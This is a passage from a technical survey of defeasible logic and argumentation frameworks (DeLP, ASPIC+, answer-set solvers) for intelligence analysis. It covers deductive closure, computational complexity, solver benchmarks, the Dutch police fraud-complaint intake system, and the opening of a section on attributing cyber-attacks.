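Philosophers similarly debate whether justified beliefs must be closed under deduction, and the usual reason for doubt is that risk accumulates. If the flight record and the intercept are each right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, both are right only 64% of the time. An analyst who accepts anything above 75% would accept v and m separately but would not accept b on that basis.

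This is a good argument against closure as a universal law, but it does not justify DeLP's answer in the Vienna case. Without the passport stamp, DeLP accepts b, so its answer is not based on accumulated risk. The stamp should also reduce confidence in the other two reports. If each of the three is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, learning that they cannot all be right lowers each one's chance of being right to about 59%. The analyst in this example would then accept none of them, which is also the result under cautious answer sets and the grounded extension.

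Prakken takes a position between the two. He agrees with García and Simari that closure should hold in general only for conclusions that nothing can attack. In other cases, he thinks the need for closure depends on whether the ranking of arguments should satisfy certain technical conditions, which depends on the kind of knowledge in the program.

#### The price of reversed rules

For systems that do not use classical logic, Caminada and Amgoud propose adding the reversed forms of the strict rules. They proved that their own system, which had no rankings, then satisfies closure and indirect consistency under the grounded extension, provided that the enlarged set of strict rules is consistent. Alsinet, Chesñevar and Godo, in *A Level-based Approach to Computing Warranted Arguments in Possibilistic Defeasible Logic Programming*, object that this can turn a valid program into an invalid one.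 An example with the same structure as theirs has three facts and two strict rules:

```
boarded.    ¬reached_vienna.    ¬diverted.
boarded, landed_in_vienna  →  reached_vienna
¬landed_in_vienna          →  diverted
```

Nothing follows from these rules as they stand, so DeLP accepts the program. With the reversed form `boarded, ¬reached_vienna → ¬landed_in_vienna`, we can derive that the flight was diverted, which contradicts a fact. DeLP then rejects the program, so the analyst gets no answers.

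Whether this counts against the reversed forms depends on how the analyst reads strict rules. Alsinet and colleagues read them as allowing inference in one direction only, so the original program is sound. But if each rule also holds without exception, the three facts and two rules cannot all be true, and the reversed form has exposed a mistake. Analysts usually intend the second reading when they write that somebody cannot be in two cities at once, so the warning is useful, but less so because one bad record also stops every other query.

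Alsinet and colleagues propose a method that needs no reversed forms. Their system, a variant of DeLP, gives every uncertain rule a degree between 0 and 1, and a conclusion gets the lowest degree among the rules it depends on. The method considers conclusions from the highest degree to the lowest. At each level, it applies the strict rules and checks whether the candidates contradict each other or the conclusions it has already accepted. If several candidates of equal degree jointly cause a contradiction, it blocks all of them.

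In the Vienna case with equal degrees, m and c are consistent with each other, but adding v produces a contradiction, so the method blocks v. It blocks m and c by the same reasoning, so nothing remains, as in the grounded extension. If the intercept has degree 0.9, the passport stamp 0.8 and the flight record 0.7, the method accepts m and c and rejects v.

#### When reversed forms are not enough

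In DeLP, a ranking can break closure even if the program contains every reversed form. García and colleagues give a last-link example whose program has one strict rule and one of its two reversed forms. The version below adds the other reversed form, and closure still fails. A is the highest grade:

```
d1 (C):  taxi receipt           ⇒  e     courier in Vienna on Monday evening
d2 (A):  e                      ⇒  s     he did not leave Vienna before Tuesday
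d3 (B):  neighbour's statement  ⇒  ¬n    he did not spend Monday night in Vienna
         e, s                   →  n
         e, ¬n                  →  ¬s
         s, ¬n                  →  ¬e
```

The argument for s ends with d2, which has grade A. The argument for ¬s uses e and ¬n, so its last defeasible rules are d1 and d3. Its lowest grade is C, so its attack on s fails. The argument for n uses e and s, so its last defeasible rules are d1 and d2. Its lowest grade is also C, so it loses to the neighbour's statement, which has grade B. Nothing else attacks e. DeLP accepts that the courier was in Vienna on Monday evening, that he did not leave before Tuesday and that he did not spend the night there.

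Replacing DeLP's conditions on argumentation lines with the grounded game does not help, because none of the three accepted arguments has a defeater. The rule `s, ¬n → ¬e` should supply one, but any argument that uses it must derive e to reach s. Such an argument would rely on e to conclude ¬e, and DeLP excludes self-contradictory arguments.

ASPIC+ allows this argument, whose last defeasible rules, d2 and d3, both outrank d1. It therefore defeats the argument for e, and with it the argument for s. Only ¬n remains, and the result is consistent and closed. García and colleagues point out that nobody can prove closure and indirect consistency for ASPIC+ with rankings in general unless it admits self-contradictory arguments, even though DeLP's ban on them seems sensible.

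## How much computing each method needs

A method may treat the Vienna case sensibly and still take too long on a file with thousands of reports. The time depends partly on the question, since checking whether a claim belongs to every preferred extension is harder than checking whether it belongs to the grounded extension. It also depends on how the software computes the answer, and two common ways of preparing a program can make it many times larger before reasoning begins.

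### Classes of problem

Computer scientists sort yes-or-no questions by how fast the time needed grows with the size of the input in the worst case:

- P contains the questions that a computer can answer within a time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square.
- NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check within such a time.
- coNP contains the questions for which every "no" has such a proof.
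- The second level of the polynomial hierarchy contains the questions that would belong to NP or coNP if the checker could get instant answers to NP questions.

Deciding whether some consistent story puts a suspect at the scene is typically an NP problem, because one such story proves it. Deciding whether every consistent story does is typically a coNP problem, because one counterexample disproves it. Governatori, Maher and Olivieri describe typical problems at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy as formulas with two layers, such as "is there a choice of these values that works for every choice of those?"

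A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. All known algorithms for NP-complete and coNP-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case, though many real instances are easy.

### What a query costs

The table covers programs without variables.

| Method | Question | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Defeasible logic | Is the literal accepted? | Linear |
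| Well-founded semantics | Is the literal true? | P |
| Normal answer-set program | Is there an answer set? Is the literal in at least one? | NP-complete |
| Normal answer-set program | Is the literal in all answer sets? | coNP-complete |
| Disjunctive answer-set program | Any of these three questions | Second level, complete |
| ASPIC+, last link | Is the literal in the grounded extension? | P |
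| ASPIC+, last link | Is it in some preferred or stable extension? | NP-complete |
| ASPIC+, last link | Is it in all stable extensions? | coNP-complete |
| ASPIC+, last link | Is it in all preferred extensions? | Second level, complete |
| ASPIC+, weakest link, elitist | Is it in the grounded extension? | NP-hard |
| DeLP | Is this set of rules an argument for the literal? | P |
| DeLP | Is the literal warranted? | coNP-hard, even without a ranking |

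#### Defeasible logic and the well-founded semantics

The linear result comes from Maher's *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity*. Maher's algorithm first rewrites the program to remove defeaters and rankings, which lengthens it by at most a constant factor. It then simplifies the rules by deleting accepted literals from their conditions and deleting any rule that has an unprovable literal as a condition.

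In the informant case, the algorithm deletes the three reports from the conditions of their rules. Two unconditional rules then contradict each other about hostile control (k), so k is unprovable and the algorithm deletes `k ⇒ ¬meeting`. Nothing now opposes the meeting, so the algorithm accepts it. The algorithm deletes each condition and rule at most once, so a program twice as long takes about twice the time.

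The well-founded semantics takes longer to compute because it requires repeated passes over the whole program. Each pass takes linear time, and every two passes settle at least one more literal until nothing changes, so the total time grows at worst with the square of the program's size.

#### Answer sets

A file with 40 separate disputes like the one about hostile control, each between two equal sources, produces a program with 2⁴⁰ answer sets, more than a trillion. A solver can check whether a literal is in all of them without listing them. It adds a constraint that rules out answer sets containing the literal, then searches for one that remains. If it finds one, the literal is not a cautious conclusion. Otherwise, it must search again without the constraint to confirm that the program has any answer sets.

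For a normal program, checking a proposed answer set is quick because the solver only has to form the reduct and derive what follows, so questions about these programs stay within NP and coNP. If rules have disjunctions in their conclusions, the reduct may no longer have a single set of consequences, and the solver must also check that no proper subset of the proposed answer set satisfies the reduct. That check is coNP-complete. Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob proved in 1995 that questions about disjunctive programs can be as hard as any problem at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

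Analysts can often avoid this extra computing. They can write the tip that the buyer works for A or for B as two normal rules. One concludes A if the program cannot derive B, and the other concludes B if it cannot derive A. This replacement keeps the same answer sets as long as neither alternative helps to derive the other.

#### Last link and weakest link

Lehtonen and colleagues proved in 2024 that, under last link, adding a ranking to ASPIC+ does not move any of these questions into a harder complexity class with either the elitist or the democratic comparison. Whether an attack succeeds depends only on the attacking argument and the rule or premise it attacks, so the software can ignore the rest of the attacked argument.

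Weakest link depends on the whole argument, so the same rule can be safe in one argument and vulnerable in another. Suppose premises a and b each strictly imply that the courier was in Vienna, and a defeasible rule concludes from this that he visited the embassy. In an example with this structure from the 2024 paper, a rival argument ranks below the argument from a but not below the argument from b. The grounded extension contains both premises and the argument from a, but not the argument from b, although every rule and premise in the argument from b also occurs in accepted arguments. A list of accepted rules and premises is therefore not enough to describe the extension.

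Elitist weakest link, the comparison that took the informant's poor grade into account in the phone example, makes computation harder. Finding the grounded extension under it is NP-hard, and the questions about stable extensions move up to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

#### DeLP

Cecchi, Fillottrani and Simari showed in *An Analysis of the Computational Complexity of DeLP through Game Semantics* that checking a proposed argument takes polynomial time. A computer derives everything that follows from the rules, checks whether any literal appears with its negation, and then removes the defeasible rules one at a time to see whether any is unnecessary. They left the complexity of warrant open but conjectured that it is beyond P, and they suspected the same of specificity, DeLP's default ranking.

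A short construction shows that deciding warrant in DeLP is coNP-hard. Suppose a file contains thirty disputed claims, with one report for and one against each, and no ranking. An informant reports a meeting. The only objection to the meeting has twelve conditions, and each condition follows strictly from any of several positions on the disputed claims, such as "claim 4 is true" or "claim 9 is false". DeLP has an argument for the objection exactly when some consistent choice of positions satisfies all twelve conditions. Without a ranking, nothing can answer the objection, because DeLP allows only a proper defeater as a reply. So the meeting is warranted exactly when no such choice exists. Deciding whether one exists is the satisfiability problem of propositional logic, which is NP-complete.

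Without a ranking, a literal is warranted if and only if it has an argument that nothing attacks, so the complexity is at most at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. With a ranking, the lines of dispute can be long, and García and Simari warn that the dialectical tree may become quite large. They proposed building arguments, searching for defeaters and exploring the tree in parallel.

*RP-DeLP* (Alsinet, Béjar and colleagues, 2014) is a variant of DeLP with a better guarantee. It detects conflicts among three or more arguments, which standard DeLP misses in the Vienna case, and an argument can succeed only if all its subarguments do. Computing its single cautious set of conclusions takes a polynomial number of calls to a solver for NP problems. Random test programs with the same number of variables ranged from trivial to exceptionally hard, depending mainly on the size of the strict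 part.

### The number of arguments

Dvořák and Dunne divide reasoning with arguments into three steps. A system constructs the arguments and identifies the conflicts between them, finds sets of arguments that can be accepted together, and draws conclusions from those sets. Software that performs these steps in sequence can run out of time during the first.

Suppose an analyst traces a shipment through ten handovers, and two documents record each one:

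```
at_stage(0), invoice(1)  ⇒  at_stage(1)
at_stage(0), waybill(1)  ⇒  at_stage(1)
...
at_stage(9), invoice(10)  ⇒  at_stage(10)
at_stage(9), waybill(10)  ⇒  at_stage(10)
```

An argument for the last stage uses one of the two documents at each handover, so ten handovers give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 arguments for that conclusion from 20 rules. Twenty handovers give more than a million arguments from 40 rules. Defeasible logic and answer-set solvers work on the 40 rules without listing the combinations.

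The number of arguments grows when several documents support the same handover. If each handover had only one document, there would be a single argument for the last stage. Software that builds arguments can therefore process a sparsely documented file easily, but a well-documented file can produce more arguments than it can handle.

### Reasoning without building the arguments

*An Answer Set Programming Approach to Argumentative Reasoning in the ASPIC+ Framework* (Lehtonen, Wallner and Järvisalo, 2020) represents extensions by their premises and defeasible rules, since an extension that contains a million arguments may use only 40 defeasible rules. The method applies to ASPIC+ without rankings. An answer-set solver chooses a set of premises and defeasible rules, derives everything that follows from it, and marks the rules and premises that these conclusions attack. Constraints then remove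 sets that attack themselves or fail the conditions of the chosen semantics. Each remaining answer set describes one extension. The method handled programs with thousands of statements.

To check whether some stable extension supports a claim, the software adds a constraint that the claim must follow, and the answer is yes if an answer set remains. To check whether all stable extensions support it, the software instead adds a constraint that the claim must not follow, and the answer is yes if no answer set remains.

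The 2024 paper extended the method to rankings under last link and compared the resulting system, ASPforASPIC, with PyArg, which first builds the arguments and their conflicts. Both systems use the solver clingo, so the comparison isolates the effect of building arguments on running time. The test programs were randomly generated with 50 to 2,100 atoms, five programs for each size. Each atom had one to five rules leading to it, and each rule had one to five conditions. Half the rules were strict. Each run was limited to ten minutes and 32 GB of memory. The table shows how many programs each system solved, and its average time on those, when deciding whether some stable extension supports a claim under the elitist comparison.

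| Atoms | PyArg | ASPforASPIC |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 of 5 (20.8 s) | 5 of 5 (0.1 s) |
| 100 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 (0.3 s) |
| 400 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 (11.6 s) |
| 1,200 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 (175.5 s) |
| 1,600 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 (422.6 s) |
| 1,800 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 (569.5 s) |

Under the democratic comparison, ASPforASPIC solved every program with up to 1,900 atoms. Rankings also helped on a related question about complete extensions. The system solved 102 programs with the democratic comparison and 86 with the elitist one, while an earlier version that ignored the rankings solved 81. A ranking makes some attacks fail, which probably leaves the solver fewer combinations to check.

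Random programs are a severe test for PyArg because they have several rules for most atoms, which multiplies the number of arguments. The handwritten model of the baseball lawsuit has 38 rules, and most of its conclusions are unlikely to have five separate derivations. The results are therefore a better guide to how PyArg performs when software extracts hundreds of overlapping claims from a stream of reports than to how it performs on a small handwritten case.

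#### Questions at the second level

A single search by an answer-set solver on a normal program is not enough to decide whether every preferred extension supports a claim. Lehtonen, Wallner and Järvisalo (2021), in *Harnessing Incremental Answer Set Solving for Reasoning in Assumption-Based Argumentation*, used a series of searches instead. Their procedure for assumption-based argumentation looks for a counterexample:

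1. Find a complete set of assumptions that does not support the claim. If there is none left, the answer is yes.
2. Enlarge the set as far as possible without supporting the claim.
3. Check whether any larger complete set contains this one. If not, it is a preferred set that does not support the claim, and the answer is no.
4. Otherwise, exclude the set and everything it contains from the search, and return to step 1.

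In the sponsor case, step 1 would find the set that accepts neither sponsor, which does not support the military purpose. Step 2 could add nothing to this set, because accepting either sponsor would also support the purpose. Step 3 would find the larger sets that accept sponsor A or B, so step 4 would exclude the first set. Step 1 would then find no other candidate, and the answer would be yes. The procedure was considerably faster than an earlier method that used asprin, the system for ranking whole answer sets.

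Software can often avoid the long search. Every complete, preferred and stable extension contains the grounded extension. Under last link, a program can compute the grounded extension first, in polynomial time, and report its conclusions. It then needs the long search only for claims that the grounded extension leaves undecided.

### The semantics and the solver are separate choices

The systems in this table do not all compute the same thing, but they rely on only two kinds of general-purpose engine:

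| System | What it computes | Engine |
|---|---|---|
| ASPforASPIC | ASPIC+ extensions, directly from the rules | Answer-set solver |
| PyArg | ASPIC+ extensions, after building the arguments | Answer-set solver |
| The 2021 procedure | Preferred sets in assumption-based argumentation | Answer-set solver, called repeatedly |
| RP-DeLP | One cautious set of conclusions | Satisfiability solver |

An analyst cannot tell how a tool treats conflicts just from knowing that it runs on clingo. Clingo returns two answer sets for the standard answer-set encoding of the sponsor case, and both include the military purpose. For an encoding of the grounded extension, it returns one answer set, which does not include that purpose. An answer set of the first program is an account of what happened, while an answer set of the second describes which rules and premises the argumentation semantics accepts.

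The separation also lets a team switch to a faster solver without changing its rules or semantics, which may be enough to fix a slow query. PyArg and ASPforASPIC implement the same semantics, but at 100 atoms PyArg solved nothing, while ASPforASPIC took a third of a second.

### Grounding

Most background rules contain variables, because nobody wants to write a separate rule for each traveller. Before solving, a program called a grounder replaces the variables with names from the file, the step that caused Baral and colleagues so much trouble with dates. Consider a rule about who could have met:

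```
in(X,P,D), in(Y,P,D)  ⇒  could_have_met(X,Y,D)
```

With 300 people, 50 places and 30 days, a rule about two people being in the same place on the same day has 300 × 300 × 50 × 30 = 135 million possible instances. Almost all of them are useless because no reports place those two people there on that day. If the file contains 600 location reports, there are 600 × 600 = 360,000 pairs of reports, and only the pairs that agree on place and day satisfy the rule's conditions. A good grounder produces only the instances that match those pairs.

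Answer-set systems have had good grounders for years, but ASPIC+ had none of its own until *Grounding Rule-Based Argumentation Using Datalog* introduced one called ANGRY. It translates the ASPIC+ rules into Datalog, a database query language, and treats defeasible rules as if nothing opposed them. ANGRY then keeps only the rule instances whose conditions a Datalog engine can derive. In the paper's example, the rule `f(X,Y) → b(X)` with the names 1 and 2 has four instances, but only one is needed because the only fact is f(1,2).

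ANGRY saves more computation by settling easy conflicts in advance. If facts and strict rules alone refute a premise, no extension that the method covers can use it, so ANGRY drops the premise and the rules that depend on it. It also turns conclusions that follow from facts and strict rules alone into facts. These steps do not change the conclusions under the complete, grounded, preferred or stable semantics.

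In one experiment, ANGRY combined with ASPforASPIC solved 16 of 20 legal reasoning problems, while Arg2P, the only other system found that accepts ASPIC+-like rules with variables, solved 6. A second experiment used random programs with 43,200 to 655,584 atoms in the knowledge base and a limit of 20 minutes and 32 GB. The table shows how many programs out of 20 ANGRY grounded.

| Rules | Up to 3 variables per rule | Up to 4 | Up to 5 | Up to 7 |
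|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| 20 | 16 | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| 40 | 14 | 13 | 11 | 5 |
| 80 | 15 | 13 | 8 | 0 |
| 160 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

The number of variables matters more than the number of rules. The researchers assume that real rules seldom need more than four or five variables, but an analyst can easily reach that number. For example, "Person X met person Y in place P on day D, according to source S" has five. Splitting such a rule in two helps. The first rule could derive who was where on which day from any source, so that the rule about meetings no longer needs a variable for the source.

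On translated answer-set problems, ANGRY produced slightly larger output than Gringo, a mature answer-set grounder, and took longer. ANGRY also does not yet support rankings. A team that needs both variables and graded sources in ASPIC+ must therefore ground the rules another way or write the conflict policy directly as an answer-set program.

### Large files

When rules contain variables, answering a query can take an exponential amount of computing, even in defeasible logic. Maher and colleagues prove this for their scalable variant, which is linear without variables. However, the exponential growth comes from the rules, and an intelligence file usually grows by gaining facts. Cecchi and colleagues distinguish how computing grows with the database under a fixed query from how it grows with longer queries. If the rules stay the same and none has more than four variables, the number of rule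 instances grows at most with the fourth power of the number of names, and usually far more slowly.

The variant also saves time because it does not have to show that literals are unprovable. With 10,000 people, 500 places and 30 days, there are 150 million statements about who was where on which day, and nearly all of them are unprovable. Maher and colleagues report that the variant can handle billions of facts. But it accepts fewer conclusions when one source outranks another, as in the informant case, so it is better suited to screening travel or phone records than to the final assessment of a contested report.

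### Updating instead of starting again

A file changes every day, and most new reports concern only a small part of it. A report about a rented warehouse cannot affect the conclusion about whether the courier was in Vienna unless some chain of rules connects the two. Alfano, Greco and colleagues use this in *Incremental computation for structured argumentation over dynamic DeLP knowledge bases* (2021). Their method keeps graphs of which results could be affected by adding or removing a piece of knowledge, and leaves the other answers unchanged. In their experiments it recomputed fewer answers and was significantly faster than recomputing everything, even when several updates arrived together. A similar approach for abstract argumentation frameworks, which recomputes an extension for a small affected part, was about a hundred times faster on average in experiments.

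Incremental updating has to follow conflicts as well as support. In the passenger example, the baggage refund defeats the argument that the courier cancelled, and this is the only way it affects whether he flew. Strict rules can connect reports that look unrelated, because a new fact may make an existing argument inconsistent and remove it from the program. A file with many strict rules about who can be where may therefore have few separate parts, in which case incremental updating saves less computation. The saving also applies only to evidence that has already arrived, since working out whether future evidence could change an answer is a harder problem.

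## Deciding which missing evidence to collect

An analyst who cannot settle a question from the evidence on file has to decide what to look for next and when to stop looking. Much of the missing evidence would not change the answer. Researchers working with the Netherlands Police have defined two notions that help with these decisions. A conclusion is stable if no further information can change its status. A piece of information is relevant if it could help to make the conclusion stable.

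### Stability and relevance

Odekerken, Lehtonen and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+ under Incomplete Information*, define both notions for ASPIC+ with defeasible rules and the grounded extension. Besides the rules and the known facts, they need a list of queryables, which are statements that an investigator could establish as true or false. They also give every statement one of four statuses:

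- Defended: the grounded extension contains an argument for it.
- Out: there are arguments for it, but the grounded extension defeats them all.
- Blocked: there are arguments for it, but the grounded extension contains none of them and does not defeat them all.
- Unsatisfiable: there is no argument for it.

A possible future of the file consists of the current facts and any consistent selection of queryables, including none. A statement is stable if it has the same status in every possible future. A queryable is relevant for a given status if it belongs to at least one set of new facts that would make the statement stable with that status, where every fact in the set is needed.

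The paper's main example is a web shop that may be deceiving its customers:

```
address resembles a popular shop's  ⇒  misspelling of that shop's name
misspelling                         ⇒  deception
prices unrealistically low          ⇒  deception
trustmark                           ⇒  ¬deception
```

The investigator knows only that the address resembles a popular shop's, and has yet to find out whether it is a misspelling, whether the prices are unrealistically low, and whether the shop has a trustmark. "Deception" is defended because nothing attacks the argument for it. It is not stable, because a trustmark would block it, and it would be out if the address turned out to be the company's own name and the prices were normal.

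| Status of "deception" | Smallest sets of answers that make it stable |
|---|---|
| Defended | Misspelling, no trustmark; or low prices, no trustmark |
| Blocked | Misspelling, trustmark; or low prices, trustmark |
| Out | No misspelling, normal prices |

All three questions matter if the investigator wants to establish deception, but only one answer to each can help. Each set in the first row combines "no trustmark" with one of the other two answers. *Relevance for Stability of Verification Status of a Set of Arguments* (2025) makes this distinction for abstract argumentation frameworks, calling information strongly relevant if every route to stability needs it. It therefore makes sense to check the trustmark first. If the shop has none, evidence of either a misspelling or low prices is enough to establish deception, and the other question no longer matters. If the investigator has already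 ruled out both a misspelling and low prices, the trustmark no longer matters.

Some questions look important but are irrelevant from the start. In another of the paper's examples, a shop is suspect if it pretends to be old but registered recently. It is also suspect if it has few reviews where one would expect many. A page on a review site is a reason to expect many reviews, unless the shop registered recently. Suppose a shop pretends to be old, has such a page and has few reviews. If it registered recently, the first rule makes it suspect. Otherwise, the page is a reason to expect many reviews, so the second rule does. "Suspect" is therefore stable, and the investigator need not look up the registration date, even though the date determines which argument supports the conclusion.

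Following the definitions can also mean asking a question that an analyst would skip. The courier in the earlier example phones his office whether or not he boarded. Until somebody establishes whether he boarded, the statement that he phoned is unsatisfiable. Either answer would make the statement defended, so both answers are relevant.

### The police intake system

The Dutch police receive tens of thousands of complaints a year about online trade fraud, such as fake web shops and second-hand sellers who never deliver. Odekerken explains in *Arguing with incomplete information* (2024) that the old web form left so many gaps that analysts often had to contact the complainant again. Since September 2019, citizens have been able to use an intake system that asks for the missing facts. By the time of Odekerken's thesis, it had been used more than 300,000 times.

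The citizen first describes what happened in their own words. In an invented example from the thesis, a buyer agrees to have a PlayStation sent from a distant city and receives nothing for two weeks, but does not mention whether they paid. The software searches the text for fixed patterns and extracts facts such as "the product did not arrive". The citizen can correct these on the next screen.

The system then checks whether its advice is stable, meaning that no further answer could change it. Seven statements represent the possible follow-up actions, which include accepting the complaint, consulting a human expert, treating the matter as a civil case and rejecting it. If the advice is not stable, the system lists the questions that are still relevant and selects one, such as whether the buyer paid. It repeats the check after every answer, and once the advice is stable, the system stops and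 explains it.

The rule set has 43 rules and 15 yes-or-no questions. If each question could independently be answered yes, answered no or left open, a complaint would have 3¹⁵ = 14,348,907 possible states. The designers declared some combinations of answers contradictory. For example, a citizen who ordered no package cannot have received a fake proof of delivery. This reduces the number of states to 5,443,200 and spares some citizens a question.

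A wrong recommendation does limited harm. According to the *Smart Choice Guide to Online Trading Fraud* in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, citizens can ignore the advice and file a report anyway, and the police process every report. The system can also explain which legal rules led to a question and why another question is unnecessary, according to the register.

#### Design choices

Odekerken and colleagues chose the grounded extension because it gives a single, sceptical answer, which suits criminal investigation. They left out strict rules so that police staff without training in argumentation could write and change the rules. Anyone who adds a strict rule has to keep the system's conclusions consistent and closed, which requires expert knowledge and is easy to get wrong, as the Vienna case shows.

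Even without strict rules, police experts found it hard to decide where a counterargument belonged. The police do not accept a fraud complaint until at least five days after the promised delivery date. When the designers extended the rules to attempted fraud, in which the buyer notices the trick before paying, the experts struggled to say whether the waiting period should also apply. A visual interface helped by showing how each added or removed fact changed the conclusions. It also helped when the designers gave the experts sample sets of facts and asked what the outcome should be.

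Leaving out strict rules is sensible for this task, but it limits what the rules can express. The system can mark two statements as contradictory, but it cannot represent a conflict among three statements when any two of them could be true together, as in the Vienna case. One citizen's account of a purchase seldom contains such a conflict, but reports from many sources often do.

### How hard the questions are

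Finding a statement's current status takes polynomial time, but Odekerken and colleagues proved that deciding stability is coNP-complete. A single possible future in which the status differs is enough to disprove stability. Deciding relevance is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. A fact is relevant exactly when, for some set of answers, the statement is not yet stable but becomes stable once the fact is added. Finding such a set requires considering every possible future for each candidate. Both results hold with or without a last-link ranking.

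*Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2024) reports that deciding relevance is only NP-complete for abstract frameworks under grounded semantics, where the software tracks whether a particular argument is acceptable. Solving this easier problem is not a substitute for solving the harder one. For the suspect shop, software that tracks arguments would recommend checking the registration date, because the answer could defeat the only current argument.

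The exact algorithms run on the answer-set solver clingo. To test stability, the program lets the solver add any consistent selection of queryables and requires the statement's status to change. If there is no answer set, the statement is stable. Testing relevance takes repeated searches. To check whether "no trustmark" is relevant for establishing deception, the solver might first try the answers "no trustmark, no misspelling, normal prices". These do not make "deception" stable and defended, so no subset of them can, and the algorithm excludes all the subsets. The solver might then try "no trustmark, misspelling", which does make it stable. "Misspelling" alone would not, so "no trustmark" is relevant.

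#### Tests

Odekerken and colleagues tested the algorithms on the police rule set and on randomly generated rule sets. The 351 police instances use the real rules, but with randomly chosen facts instead of actual complaints. Each run was limited to ten minutes and 32 GB of memory. The table gives the average time to determine the stability of every statement. The approximate method, from *Approximating Stability for Applied Argument-based Inquiry* (Odekerken, Bex and colleagues, 2022), does not handle rankings.

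| Rule set | Approximate | Exact | Exact, with ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police, 60 literals | 0.1 s | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| Random, 1,000 literals | 3.3 s | 0.1 s | 23.7 s |
| Random, 2,500 literals | 20.2 s | 0.4 s | 180.1 s |
| Random, 5,000 literals | 82.3 s | 1.0 s | 25 of 75 solved |

The approximate method never wrongly declares a conclusion stable, but it can miss stable ones. It gave the wrong result for 69 of the 1,689 conclusions tested on the police rules, about 4%, and for 109 of 714,431 on the random rules. Each miss can lead to an unnecessary question. The intake system described in the thesis uses the approximate method, but the exact one is just as fast on the police rules, so there is little reason to accept the misses.

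Checking relevance takes longer. On the police rules, checking one fact without a ranking took 0.2 seconds on average and 4.8 seconds at most. With a ranking, it took 0.4 seconds on average and 13.6 seconds at most. Among the random rule sets without a ranking, the algorithm solved every instance with up to 90 literals, but only 46 of 75 with 100 literals and 13 of 75 with 150. Checks are slowest when the file contains few facts, which is when an investigator most needs advice. Listing all the relevant facts takes longer still, although searching for them together is about twice as fast as checking them one at a time.

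### From fraud complaints to intelligence collection

An intelligence team could use the same stopping rule and the same list of relevant questions, but the police system treats every answer from a citizen as a fact that no argument can attack. If an analyst treated an informant's answers this way, a single lie could make a false conclusion stable, and the system would then advise against looking further.

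The analyst can avoid this by entering only the report as a fact, but then the police design is no longer useful. Odekerken and colleagues show that, without a ranking, an argument belongs to the grounded extension only if known facts defeat all its attackers. The content of a new report is not such a fact, because it is open to attack. In the informant case, where two equal sources disagree about whether the informant is under hostile control, the meeting would remain blocked whatever further reports arrived. Its status is therefore stable, and the system would recommend collecting nothing.

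A ranking makes collection worthwhile again. Suppose the analysts can ask a defector whom they trust more than either source. The meeting becomes defended if he denies that the informant is under hostile control, but remains blocked if he confirms it, because the rule against the meeting only ties with the informant's report. The question is relevant, although only one answer would establish the meeting. If a second, equally trusted source could still contradict the defector, his denial would not make the conclusion stable. Against an opponent who can plant reports, few conclusions will be stable until the analysts have heard from all their best sources.

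#### Questions that cost something

A citizen can answer another question in a few seconds, but an intelligence question may take months to answer or put a source at risk. It may also reveal the analysts' interest, for example if they ask a hotel in Vienna about the buyer and a clerk warns him. Odekerken and colleagues mention the burden of getting new information, but their definition of relevance does not include it or the probability of each answer. Under that definition, a question is relevant if one possible answer could help, however improbable that answer is.

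A team could estimate the effort each question takes and look for the set of answers that would make a conclusion stable with the least effort. This would show only the effort needed if every answer is as hoped. In the web-shop example, checking the prices and the trustmark may take the least effort, but if the prices are normal, the investigator still has to find out whether the address is a misspelling. The definitions also assume that asking one question does not change the answer to another, which is false if the buyer leaves Vienna because somebody has been asking about him. For such questions, the exact method's advantage over the approximate one matters more than it does for fraud complaints.

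#### Lists that are never complete

Odekerken points out that police officers know beforehand which new information they want to take into account. Analysts do not, because a defector may bring documents that nobody had thought to ask for, or a new report may mention a person who appears in none of the rules. A conclusion is stable only relative to the list of queryables, so a tool for analysts should display that list next to the word "stable".

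New evidence may also require new rules. Odekerken and colleagues leave this to future work, along with whether new information could enter the file as a premise that other arguments can attack. *Expressivity Results for Structured Argumentation Frameworks with Uncertain Rules and Premises* (2025) studies versions of ASPIC+ in which rules as well as premises may be uncertain.

Analysts can add a queryable for each important claim, such as "a top-grade source that is not on our list denies this". Many conclusions will then no longer be stable. Adding the queryables one at a time lets the analysts find out which claims a conclusion depends on. If a denial that the informant met anyone would change the assessment, but a denial that the buyer works for organisation A would not, they know to recheck the claim about the meeting.

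## Tests on attributing cyber-attacks

Attributing a cyber-attack, or deciding who carried it out, is especially hard because an attacker can easily plant evidence, for example by copying another group's tools or leaving traces of a foreign language in the code. Researchers have tested defeasible rules more directly on this problem than on any other in intelligence. Some added probabilities to DeLP, and others ranked hand-written rules about technical and political evidence.

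### Adding probabilities to DeLP

*An Argumentation-Based Framework to Address the Attribution Problem in Cyber-Warfare* (Shakarian, Simari and colleagues, 2014) proposes a system called InCA (Intelligent Cyber Attribution), which keeps two models. The environmental model contains statements to which an analyst can give a probability, such as "the author compiled the malware on an English-language system". The analytical model is a DeLP program with presumptions, and its rules may conflict. Each fact, presumption and rule has an annotation, which is a condition that must be true in the environmental model for the item to belong to the program.

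A world settles every statement in the environmental model as true or false. In each world, the annotations leave an ordinary DeLP program, which gives ordinary answers. The probability of a conclusion then lies between two bounds:

- The lower bound is the total probability of the worlds in which DeLP warrants the conclusion.
- The upper bound is the total probability of the worlds in which DeLP does not warrant its denial.

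In a variant of the informant case, an estimated 50% chance that the informant is under hostile control (k) replaces the two contradictory sources. In the worlds without k, DeLP concludes that the meeting took place. In the worlds with k, the two arguments about the meeting tie. The probability of the meeting is therefore between 50% and 100%. If the rule `k ⇒ ¬meeting` outranks the informant's rule, DeLP denies the meeting in the worlds with k, and the probability is exactly 50%. Strengthening the objection lowers the upper bound here, whereas in plain DeLP it could lead DeLP to accept the claim.

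Shakarian and colleagues work through a larger example, in which the question is whether an invented country, Baja, is capable of a cyber-attack. The analyst estimates three probabilities:

- Baja has a government cyber-security laboratory: 70–90%.
- It has at least two top universities for mathematics, science and engineering: 70–90%.
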